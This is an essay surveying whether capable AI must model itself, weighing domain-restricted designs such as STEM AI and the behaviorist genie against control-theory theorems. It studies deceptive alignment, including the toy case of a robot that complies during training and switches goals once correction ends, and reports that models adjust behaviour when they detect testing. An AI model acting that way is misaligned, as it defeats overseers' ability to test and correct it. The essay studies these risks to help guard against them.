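# Whether competent AI systems must model themselves, and what that means for designs meant to lack self-knowledge

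## Designs that limit what an AI knows about itself

A domain-restricted AI is one that its designers make capable in some subjects, such as physics or chemistry, but keep ignorant of others, such as human minds or the system itself. Several AI safety researchers have proposed building one. They reason that an advanced system could deceive its overseers only if it knew a good deal about how people think and about its own position as something that people test and correct. A system without that knowledge might still design a drug or a new material, but it would struggle to deceive anyone.

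The main objection to these designs comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Critics cite theorems from the 1970s to argue that a system must model anything it controls well, and that it must also model itself because its own actions affect what happens next. If they are right, a system cannot be both competent and ignorant of itself, at least if it acts. But "model itself" can mean several things, and the designs differ in how much self-knowledge they try to remove.

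### STEM AI

The simplest design is STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), one of the proposals compared in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internals to work out what it is computing, to check that the model's computations concern only those problems. Hubinger's stated aim is to avoid modelling humans, but the design also implies excluding self-knowledge, since the developers, the training run and the computer are not part of an abstract chemistry problem.

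Hubinger expects that, in the limit, the best possible STEM problem-solver would be dangerous, because it would acquire intermediate goals that put it at odds with people. The proposal therefore depends on the sandbox stopping such a solver from arising in practice. But a model limited to chemistry could still build a second model without that limit. Hubinger thinks developers might close this gap by preventing the trained model from running any optimisation of its own, or by permitting only "myopic" optimisation, in which the model scores an output by a fixed standard regardless of the output's consequences. He hopes either condition would be easier to enforce on a model that doesn't represent humans, partly because a model that represents agents is more likely to become agent-like.

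He then asked whether anyone would build such a system. He left open the question of training competitiveness, which is whether a leading team could use this method without losing its lead, because the answer depended on how hard STEM problems would prove for machine learning compared with language. He counted performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want AI for, among the biggest sticking points. Protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous economic gains, so a narrow system might be worth having. But STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot help with aligning later AI systems, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. Its owners could end up with technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without learning any more about how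 to make that AI safe.

### The case against human models

Hubinger refers readers to *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, for the reasons to keep people out of the model. In their main example, a city wants an AI to design its mass transit system. Engineers run the AI on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments. Whether the engineers should trust these designs depends on what the AI knows about people. If it knows nothing about them, a design's appeal is decent evidence of its quality, because the AI had no way to aim for appeal. If it has learned what people approve of, the design may owe its appeal to that knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence in the audit. They compare it to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose score reveals less about their grasp of the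 subject as it rises.

Keeping a system ignorant of its auditors does not make their audit fully independent. Each time engineers reject a bad design or debug the system, they still select for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than the pressure inside a system that can consult a model of its auditors as it works.

They also worry about ordinary programming errors, such as one that makes the system pursue an objective without limit or reverses a sign in the objective. With an objective about solving puzzles, such an error would produce an impersonal disaster, but with one that refers to human preferences, it could produce the outcomes people most want to avoid, because the system already contains the information needed to find them. OpenAI later had a small accident of this type when a code change reversed the sign of the reward while its researchers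 were fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. Human raters had been giving very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else.

Manipulation is the third concern. A system that can predict what mistakes people will make and how they will respond to its behaviour has most of what it needs to hide its activity or talk its way past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think a design that models people is close to one that manipulates them.

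They do not think exclusion is easy, though. A transit system is for people to ride, so a transit problem can hardly be specified without mentioning them. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it, especially if the setter has encoded a human problem in it. This matters for self-knowledge too, because a system that infers from its tasks that somebody chose them is close to inferring that somebody chose them for it.

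In 2021 Garrabrant debated the strategy with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. By then Garrabrant's main reason for it had shifted towards oversight. He thought that overseers might, with decades of effort, learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them, so he thought the system had to avoid human modelling altogether. Shah accepted that a physics system might need to know little about people, but he doubted that developers could get good general reasoning without learning it from humans, which looked far easier than evolving it from scratch. He also expected the protection to fail as systems grew much smarter than humans, because a system with goals of its own would study the outside world in search of resources and could very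 quickly learn what it needed to know about people. Shah judged training under human oversight to be more than a hundred times more likely to work. Garrabrant did not claim that the STEM approach was likely to succeed. He was pessimistic about every plan and wanted researchers to explore two different kinds of risk. Much of the disagreement was about how well humans could oversee an AI's thinking.

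A listener asked how to classify reasoning about agents in general, and Garrabrant replied that it was already scary, though less so than reasoning about humans. He was unsure whether a very powerful system could do without it. He suggested that such a system might be able to manage its own thinking in a way that was not self-referential, and that perhaps this would be enough.

### The behaviorist genie

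*Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment reference website Arbital, describes an older design in which an AI may represent minds only through an approved set of model classes. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited commands, and "behaviorist" recalls the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's era who declined to discuss what goes on inside the head. The genie would understand objects and technology very well, but it would not model human minds, or "possibly its own mind", in unlimited detail.

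These designs are meant to avoid several dangers at once. One is "mindcrime", in which a simulation of a person becomes detailed enough to suffer. The AI might also deceive its programmers or model distant hostile superintelligences. The danger most directly tied to self-knowledge is recursive self-improvement, since a system that understands its own workings poorly is less able to redesign them.

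Arbital describes two ways to build the genie. In the first, a cleanly designed AI, possibly one that modifies itself, has a detector that routes a problem to the approved models when the problem is at risk of becoming one about minds. This requires a test that reliably catches every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something that humans merely affect, and another that excludes any computation that might be a person. Both tests must resist loopholes while allowing enough harmless computations for the AI to function. If the AI modifies itself, it must also not be inclined to remove the restriction.

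The second way is to build an AI that does not modify itself. Builders run algorithms they already understand on a very large computing cluster and shape the system so that it has little ability to model people. Human monitors might approve each new subject before the system may think about it, which would be hard if the system took up a new one every second. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* points out a subtler weakness. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators that do arithmetic in a way their brains do not. An AI barred from thinking in a certain way might likewise build something in its surroundings to do that thinking for it, which is Hubinger's sandbox gap again.

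Both versions need what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, calls epistemic exclusion, which means that an AI does not model some chosen part of reality. In *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), he asks how one would build an AI that predicts everything else in the world superbly but has no idea what is in your basement. This is difficult because most facts connect to many others. An AI under pressure to be accurate about the rest of the house would probably construct something that worked as a basement model without technically being one. The same difficulty arises in mathematics. An AI that must never learn whether 333 is prime might be asked to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), which would reveal that it is not. Yudkowsky allows that an imperfect exclusion could still be good enough in practice. But for an AI that acts, its own behaviour is harder to exclude than a basement, because that behaviour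 affects the things the AI is trying to predict.

In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote that it would be shocking if people gave up so much capability for safety. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably surface some other way. That is a good reason not to rely on ignorance alone, but it has less force against ignorance as one precaution among others. Arbital's proposal is closer to the second approach, since the genie would still need most of the usual safety work.

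Other designs try to make the system safe by having it only predict or explain. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes an oracle whose world model contains no concept of "me", and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI".

### Three levels of self-model

A self-model is any part of a system that carries information about the system and that the system uses to predict or choose. This definition covers both a thermostat's correction for its own heat and a chatbot's knowledge of the company that trained it, so self-models need to be divided into narrower types.

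An AI might control a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory, choosing experiments, measuring reagents, loading vials into a heater and reading results from a spectrometer. Its engineers might want it to be excellent at chemistry and to know as little as possible about anything else.

The lowest level is the body model, which describes how the hardware under the AI's control responds to commands. A robot arm's controller might store the facts that a given motor signal turns the wrist by four degrees, that motion lags the signal by a fraction of a second, and that the gripper slips on wet glass. None of these facts describes the AI that sends the signals, and they would stay the same if an engineer swapped in a different controller.

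A policy self-model predicts the system's own future choices, computations or errors. The controller might predict that it will need the centrifuge this afternoon and so keep it free. It might order duplicate trials for one family of compounds because it has found that its yield estimates for them tend to be too high. Or it might predict that planning a long synthesis will take it four minutes, and allow for that time before turning on the heater. These predictions are all about the system making the decisions, but they could be accurate even if the system had no information about where it came from.

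Situational awareness, at the top, means knowing that one is a trained AI, knowing facts about one's training, testing or deployment, and using them. For the arm, this would mean representing that its controller is a neural network, that engineers are scoring this week's runs, and that they will retrain the network if the scores are too low. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) set three conditions in *Taken out of context*. The model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models of its kind, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and hold this knowledge as knowledge about itself. They explain the last condition with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. By the same reasoning, an arm whose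 controller had learned the contents of every machine learning textbook would still lack situational awareness if nothing connected that knowledge to the controller itself.

"Knowing" here implies nothing about consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, treats situational awareness as a matter of degree that researchers can test through behaviour. Ngo and colleagues define it broadly, including a model's grasp of what it does and does not know. That knowledge fits better at the policy level, because a system can predict its own mistakes without representing that it was trained.

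General-purpose language models already have a good deal of situational awareness. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that frontier models accurately distinguish being tested from serving users and adjust their responses to match. A designer who wants a system without situational awareness therefore has to depart from the usual way of building AI.

### Which level the designs must exclude

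The argument that self-ignorance protects against deception is clearest in a toy case from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues. Trainers want a robot on a small grid to reach corner A, but training has left it with the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the trainers correct it only after the first two runs. If it heads for B at once, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it deceives them by going to A twice and then switches to B, it reaches B three times.

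The deception works only because the robot knows the schedule. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this kind of deception. The system must care about what happens after its next correction, represent the fact that it is being selected for a particular objective, and expect the threat of correction to end. If it doesn't represent that selection, it has no reason to give up anything now.

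Suppose the laboratory's engineers want pure products, but training has left the arm's controller aiming for quantity instead. With situational awareness, the controller could make pure products during the trial week and switch to quantity afterwards. A controller with the same goal but only a body model and a policy self-model would aim for quantity from the start, so the engineers would find the impure products during the trial and retrain it.

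So the safety case has to exclude the top level, including parts of it that Berglund and colleagues' definition doesn't cover. Hubinger and colleagues note that a deceptive system needs to know only that it is being selected, not who or what is selecting it. Joe Carlsmith goes a little further in *Scheming AIs* (2023), suggesting that a model that doesn't know who it is or what year it is might still conclude that it will do better by performing well in training and finding out the rest later. An arm could know nothing about neural networks, its manufacturer or the date and still represent the one fact that matters, which is that its current results affect what it will become.

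The genie's designers want to restrict more of the AI's self-knowledge. Because they worry about self-improvement, they have a reason to limit its detailed knowledge of its own algorithm, which is policy-level knowledge. They could still tolerate letting the AI have a coarse model of its own policy, such as the arm's knowledge that it habitually reserves the centrifuge.

Lower levels of self-knowledge also matter because a system might use them to work out more about itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently advanced system might reason about why it is the way it is, notice how well suited it is to some goal, and infer the selection process that made it so. Carlsmith's example starts at a still lower level, with a robot butler that must know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants. He expects that builders would by default give it about as much self-knowledge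 as a human butler has, but he leaves open that capable systems might lack situational awareness if developers tried hard to prevent it.

The objection from control theory therefore depends on a stronger claim than it first appears to. Even if the arm cannot pour a reagent without a model of its own joints, and perhaps cannot plan a day's work without predicting its own choices, the designs fail only if the same competence also requires the arm to represent that something is training or testing it.

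## The view that competent control requires a self-model

The argument that a competent agent must know itself takes only three steps:

1. A controller that steers a system well must contain a model of that system.
2. An agent acting in the world is part of the system it steers, because what happens next depends on its own movements, errors and later decisions.
3. So an agent that steers the world well must contain a model of itself.

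Suppose the laboratory arm has to hold a reaction at 80 degrees. The temperature depends on the room, the insulation and how often the arm opens the heater door, so a forecast that leaves out the arm will be wrong.

Step 1 is supposed to have been proved. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* collects cases of psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists citing the good regulator theorem or the internal model principle as showing that good control needs a model, including one in a paper of advice for new robotics graduate students. But the theorems give "model" and "system" exact meanings, and the argument works only if those meanings stay the same from step 1 to step 3. The argument would rule out a domain-restricted design only if the self-model in step 3 also included situational awareness, which none of the steps mentions.

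### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby wanted to show that anyone who designs a regulator has to build a model, even if they don't intend to. In their setting, disturbances D affect a system with states S. A regulator produces responses R, and a fixed rule assigns each combination of response and state an outcome in a set Z. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant, and the disturbances include the wind, the light and the angle of the bird's flight. R covers what happens inside the hunter's brain, and S covers the bird, the gun and everything else that matters outside it.

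They then need a measure of success. Counting hits would be natural, but they use entropy, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the same outcome happens every time, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as small as possible. This standard is slightly odd, since a hunter who misses every time also achieves zero entropy. Thobani relays a charitable reading that Conant and Ashby may have thought confining the outcome was the hard part and choosing where to confine it was up to the designer.

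The main lemma is that under an optimal regulator each state of the system leads to exactly one outcome. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes brings the reaction to 80 degrees and sometimes to 81, and that over all states 80 comes up 60% of the time and 81 comes up 40%. The entropy is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator aimed for 80 more often in that state, making the overall split 70 to 30, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. The same kind of change improves any regulator that lets one state lead to different outcomes, because making two probabilities more unequal lowers the entropy.

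An optimal regulator might still choose at random among several responses that all produce the same outcome. Conant and Ashby keep one of these responses for each state and discard the rest, which leaves the outcome unchanged. The regulator then has a single response to each state, which is a mapping from S to R. They call this mapping a model of the system. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but describe those as unnecessarily complex.

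The theorem establishes that the simplest of the best regulators respond consistently to the state of the system, which is much less than its title suggests. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that it had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. He points out that the proof lets the regulator see the state of the system directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. A regulator that merely copied its input to its output would count as a model.

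By Conant and Ashby's definition, even a regulator that ignores its input can count as a model. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so that every putt rolls into the hole. The simplest regulator always holds the putter at 63 degrees. A constant is a function of any variable, including the hole's position, so the putter counts as a model of the hole.

The theorem therefore gives little support to step 1 and none to step 3. S is everything in the system except the regulator, R, and nothing in the proof requires R to carry information about itself.

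### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem uses a more demanding notion of model. He gives the regulator sensor readings instead of the true state, and has it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly as if it calculated the probability of each possible state from its readings and used those probabilities to choose. But it can behave this way without doing that calculation internally.

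To force the calculation inside, he adds a delay. The regulator receives some data, stores whatever it chooses to keep, and later receives a second batch of data that determines which problem it has to solve. Four conditions must hold:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, so that the regulator has to store something between them.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without giving up optimal play.
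- The second round can pose many different problems. For any two different sets of beliefs about the system, at least one of the problems has a different best answer under each.

The regulator has to store the difference between two early readings if they justify different beliefs about the system, because some later problem will depend on that difference. If they justify the same beliefs, storing the difference would waste memory. The regulator's memory must therefore match, up to relabelling, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's states after seeing the early data, and most people would accept that as a model.

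In the laboratory, the arm might scan a sample in the morning and receive instructions in the afternoon to run one of several hundred procedures on it. In the meantime, it has to store any information that one of those procedures could depend on. If some of them require a firm grip, the state of the system includes the wear on the gripper, and the arm needs a body model. But it would need to store the fact that engineers planned to retrain it on Friday only if the best way to carry out some procedure depended on that fact.

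Even this requirement may be too strong. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth, argues that an agent needs to model only what affects its utility. It gives the example of reinforcement learning, where an agent can do well without a separate model of the environment by using a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given state. Wentworth commented that he fully agreed with the reply about the original theorem and at least somewhat agreed about his own.

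### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby thought poorly of regulators that react only to errors. For example, a cow's brain raises the animal's heat production when its blood cools, but the blood has to cool first, so some variation always remains. Control engineers knew that such a regulator could still drive a persistent error to zero if it had the right extra component. In the mid-1970s, Francis and Wonham proved that, for a broad class of systems, the regulator needs that component to do so.

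A small example shows what the component is. Let x be the number of degrees by which a heated chamber exceeds its target temperature, and x' the rate at which x changes. The controller adds heat at a rate u, which is negative when it cools the chamber. Heat also leaks in from outside at a constant rate d that the controller cannot measure. So:

x' = u + d, with d = 2

The obvious policy is to cool in proportion to the error, with u = −4x. Then x' = −4x + 2, and the temperature settles at x = 0.5, half a degree too warm, because the controller removes the required two units of heat only when the error is 0.5. Replacing the 4 with 40 cuts the error to 0.05, but no finite value eliminates it.

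The controller now keeps a running total of the error, z, so that z' = x, and sets u = −4x − z. The system can settle only when z stops changing, which requires x = 0. Then x' = −z + 2, so z must equal 2 for x to stay at 0. The chamber reaches this state from any starting point because x obeys x'' + 4x' + x = 0, whose solutions all decay to zero.

The value of z settles at the size of the leak, although the controller never measures the leak. If the leak changes to 5, z will settle at 5. An engineer who knew the size of the original leak could have used u = −4x − 2 without a running total, but if the leak then rose to 3, that controller would leave an error of a quarter of a degree.

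In this example the "internal model" is the running total, which engineers call an integrator. A constant leak follows the rule d' = 0, and the integrator follows the same rule, z' = 0, when the error is zero. So the controller contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. If the leak instead rose and fell as a sine wave of known frequency, the controller would need an oscillator of that frequency. The disturbance determines what the controller must contain, and nothing in z describes the controller's own rule for choosing u.

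The controller does contain some information about its hardware. If the cooler worked at half strength, z would settle at 4, because the controller would need to command twice as much cooling. The designer also had to know that negative u cools the chamber, since with the sign reversed the temperature would keep moving away from its target. These are fragments of a body model, but the controller cannot distinguish them from facts about the room, because z = 4 could mean a weak cooler or a large leak. If the two units of heat came from the controller's own electronics, it would cancel them in the same way, without representing their source.

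### What the principle assumes

*Adaptation Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2002) describes the internal model principle as a template for many theorems, each with its own technical conditions. Some condition is always necessary, because a system whose output is always zero adapts perfectly without modelling anything. Francis and Wonham required the controller to keep working when the equipment it controls is altered. Sontag instead required the output to respond to sudden changes in the input.

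Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that needs only sets and functions. He divides the world into an exosystem that generates the signals, a controller, and a plant, which is the equipment under control. His first theorem has four assumptions:

- The exosystem's state eventually fixes the states of the controller and the plant.
- Regulation becomes perfect.
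- The controller receives outside input only when there is an error.
- Its states, followed over time, reveal the state of the exosystem.

From these he proves that, while regulation is perfect, the controller's states correspond one to one with those of the exosystem and change by the same rule. Moving the exosystem forward one step and then looking up the matching controller state gives the same result as looking up the controller state first and then moving it forward.

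In Wonham's setup, the exosystem drives the controller and the plant, but neither affects it. He compares the exosystem to an orchestra and the rest to "an attentive but passive audience". *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption explicit by treating the environment as autonomous, so that it receives no input from the controller. This assumption is a problem for the self-model argument because step 2 places the agent inside the system it has to model. The internal model principle therefore cannot support step 1 in the form that step 3 needs.

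It also concerns perfect regulation, which many competent systems don't need. A laboratory that could tolerate an error of a twentieth of a degree could use the stronger feedback without the integrator. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, recall that for linear systems an internal model is both necessary and sufficient for robust tracking. They then show that this doesn't extend to a wider class of problems, by giving a counterexample in which no smooth controller of finite size can achieve exact regulation robustly.

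The sense of "model" is weak here too. Sontag applies his theorem to *E. coli*, whose swimming behaviour adapts to a constant level of a chemical in its surroundings. In the equations he studies, the bacterium's total concentration of receptors acts as an integrator, so the bacterium contains an internal model of a constant signal. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring can also meet the criteria, because its length tracks the height of the ground. The spring can't be used to predict the next bump, since its length reflects only the ground already under the wheel.

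Engineers might reply that a proper internal model has to run without continuous input from the thing it models. Thobani's counterexample is a rock that a first wave either throws up the beach or drags to the seabed. The rock's radioactive emissions act as a clock. Under a sufficiently artificial grouping, the rock's states match the later waves one to one. He proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to succeed at something.

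*The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, introduces Wonham's version of the theorem. A reader complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, and the post's author replied, "That sounds about right." On that view, the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they are doing their job, but an agent that changes the world it regulates does not satisfy them.

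### Agents that can reach many goals

The best recent support for step 1 comes from reinforcement learning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal and act to achieve it. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent can see the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals.

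Their agents need not be perfect. On every goal up to depth n, an agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. The number δ is the failure rate, and this guarantee is the regret bound. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such an agent can recover P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most:

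√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often the arm's gripper slips on wet glass. She gives the arm a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then slip at most 30 times in 100 grips, or it can press a right-hand button and then slip more than 30 times. A competent arm will press the button for the more likely result. She repeats the test with other thresholds in place of 30 to find where the arm switches buttons. If it switches at about 20, the gripper slips about a fifth of the time.

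The formula gives an error of at most 0.06 for a slip probability of 0.2, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101. At depth 1,001, the limit falls to about 0.02. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

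This result supports step 1 far better than the good regulator theorem, which Richens and colleagues criticise for counting a constant policy as a model. It does not extend to agents that are optimal only at goals due on the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be inferred from such agents' behaviour, by constructing one that is optimal whatever the probabilities are. World models become necessary when agents pursue several sub-goals over several steps.

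The recovered model predicts what happens if the agent takes a given action in a given state. If the state includes the angles of the arm's joints, the model is in effect a body model. But it takes the action as an input, so it does not predict which action the agent will choose. Predicting that would require a policy self-model, which the theorem does not provide.

The theorem is even further from showing that a competent agent needs situational awareness. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent changes such as a final shutdown. It also allows large relative errors about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 the permitted error is almost five times that probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Retraining might well be that rare. Richens and colleagues say they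 prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. For random agents, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could answer every either-or question with a coin toss and its answers would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that goals offering only two alternatives are enough to recover the model from a deterministic agent.

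The extension to hidden states requires an agent to have information about the hidden probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes points out that this is because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For a chemistry agent designed to be ignorant of its training, this means the theorem would require it to encode facts about its retraining if its goals referred to retraining, but not if they referred only to compounds and yields. Cifuentes adds that a time limit might also break the result, because the proof relies on an agent that can wander at random indefinitely.

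### From regulating oneself to modelling the environment

None of these results covers an agent that regulates itself. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show that an agent regulating its own internal state can be interpreted as having a model of its environment, rather than of itself.

In this account, an agent and its environment are two machines that exchange actions and sensor readings. An observer picks a "good set" of their joint states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The good set can also concern the agent's own condition, such as an animal's body temperature. The agent counts as a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it.

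An observer can use that collection to attribute beliefs to the agent. For each of the agent's internal states, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in the collection and treats the list as what the agent believes possible. If a thermostat's "on" state occurs only with temperatures from 19 to 22 degrees, then "on" stands for the belief that the temperature is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as new readings arrive, so an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment.

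The paper draws an informal corollary from its theorem, that anything that regulates itself well must also model its surroundings. For example, a person who keeps a steady body temperature in changing weather needs to respond to the weather. The self-model argument needs the opposite implication, that anything that regulates its environment well must also model itself, and the theorem doesn't establish this.

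The theorem of Virgo and colleagues also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They hold that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, since the observer chooses where to draw the agent's boundary and what goal to attribute to it. Because even a doorstop has a model in this sense, finding one in an AI system should neither reassure nor alarm people who worry about deception.

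### Limits on complete self-representation

If step 1 required a complete model of the whole system, including the agent, the argument would imply that no finite physical agent could be competent. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, prove that no finite physical system can fully represent its own workings. In any case of interest, the physical machinery that a system uses to extract meaningful information from its measurements has more working parts than the number of bits it can read, so it cannot take in enough data even to count those parts. Adding another component to monitor the first doesn't help, because neither can determine everything the other does.

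Fields and colleagues relate this to a theorem by Edward Moore, who showed that no finite series of tests on a sealed box can establish what function the box computes. They conclude that a self-model can at best be a rule of thumb, and that in general the system using it cannot test it.

Competent controllers exist despite the limits on complete self-representation, so competence cannot require a complete self-model. But this does little to reassure designers of domain-restricted AI, because a system needs only a few particular facts to deceive, such as that its current results affect its retraining. Those limits don't prevent it from representing such facts.

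### What survives of the argument

The theorems differ in how much self-modelling they support, and each would need a further premise to support more.

| Result | What the controller must have | Self-model supported | Premise needed to go higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A consistent response to each state of the rest of the system | None | A stricter meaning of "model", and a system that includes the regulator |
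| Wentworth | A memory of whatever later problems may depend on | Body model, if some problems depend on the hardware | Problems that depend on the agent's later choices or its training |
| Internal model principle | A copy of the process that generates the disturbance | None, beyond traces of a body model | A version for disturbances that the controller itself causes |
| Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes | The probable result of each action in each state | Body model, if the state includes the body | Goals that depend on the agent's own future policy or its training |
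| Virgo and colleagues | Beliefs about the environment that an observer can attribute to it | None | An environment that includes the agent, and a rule against trivial interpretations |

The premise for a body model is easy to meet. Any system that moves an arm through a crowded laboratory faces problems that depend on the arm, and some robots learn models of their bodies for this reason. The premise for a policy self-model is harder to meet. It holds only if the agent's later decisions affect the value of its present one and the agent has to predict those decisions because it cannot settle them all in advance. Many agents that plan over long periods may meet both conditions.

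Tasks would require situational awareness only if they depended on facts about the agent's training, testing or deployment. An agent that could reach any goal would need it, since some goals concern its own retraining. The theorems give no reason to think that an arm would need it just to be very good at chemistry.

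## The view that the self-model can stop at the body

An AI that moves a robotic arm through a crowded laboratory needs a model of the arm. The designers of a domain-restricted AI can accept this and still deny that the AI needs any information about itself beyond the arm. Their reason is that the arm's next position depends on its present position and speed, the objects around it and the command that reaches its motors, regardless of where the command came from.

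Let s be the physical state of the arm and its surroundings, u the command, s′ the state a moment later, and h the controller's history, including how engineers trained it. Then:

P(s′ | s, u, h) = P(s′ | s, u)

Once a forecast takes account of s and u, adding h doesn't improve it. A trained neural network and a hand-written program that send the same signals to the same motors will spill the same reagent. The same holds for longer plans if the controller chooses all its commands before it starts, because later commands are then inputs to the forecast and the controller doesn't have to predict them.

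The equation needs s to include everything physical that matters. That includes an engineer who will stop the arm when it behaves oddly, because the engineer is part of the surroundings. But a designer can usually leave the engineer out for a few seconds of pouring.

### What a controller needs to know

Most robot arms have a sensor in each joint that measures its angle. To calculate the hand's position from those angles, the controller needs the arm's kinematics, meaning the lengths of its links and the directions in which its joints turn. It also needs information about how far a small change in a command will move the hand.

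Suppose a robot arm that moves in a plane has an upper link of 0.4 metres and a forearm of 0.3 metres, and is fully stretched. Turning the shoulder by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, moves the hand 7 millimetres. Turning the elbow by the same angle moves it 3 millimetres. With the elbow at a right angle, the hand is half a metre from the shoulder, so the same shoulder turn moves it 5 millimetres. Engineers call the table of these sensitivities the Jacobian. It maps commands to motion, and it changes with the arm's posture.

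Masses and delays matter as well. Holding a one-kilogram flask at the end of the outstretched arm takes about 7 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder, beyond what supports the arm itself. If the hand is moving at half a metre per second and a command takes a tenth of a second to act, the hand travels 5 centimetres before it responds.

A network can learn all of this without separate equations for each part. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) trained one for a legged robot with 12 motors and a single forward-facing camera, using 100,000 simulated steps on each of several floor textures. The network takes five consecutive frames and a proposed command, and predicts six numbers that describe how the robot's position and orientation will change. To predict them well, it has to learn the robot's geometry, mass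 distribution, friction and sensor delays. The robot compares 100 candidate commands about five times a second and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

Hu, Chen and Lipson keep this model separate from any model of the task because a robot's body changes much less often than its jobs do. A tennis player who takes up badminton has to learn new rules but already knows how to run. On this account, a body model is useful partly because it leaves out the details of any particular task.

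### A robot that inferred its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that started without a model of its own shape. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its software assumed that the body was a flat arrangement of eight limbs but did not specify which arrangement.

The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for 15 candidate bodies that would have tilted the same way in simulation. The robot next made the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most, since the result would rule out the most candidates. After 16 movements, the program kept the most accurate candidate and used it to search for a way to walk.

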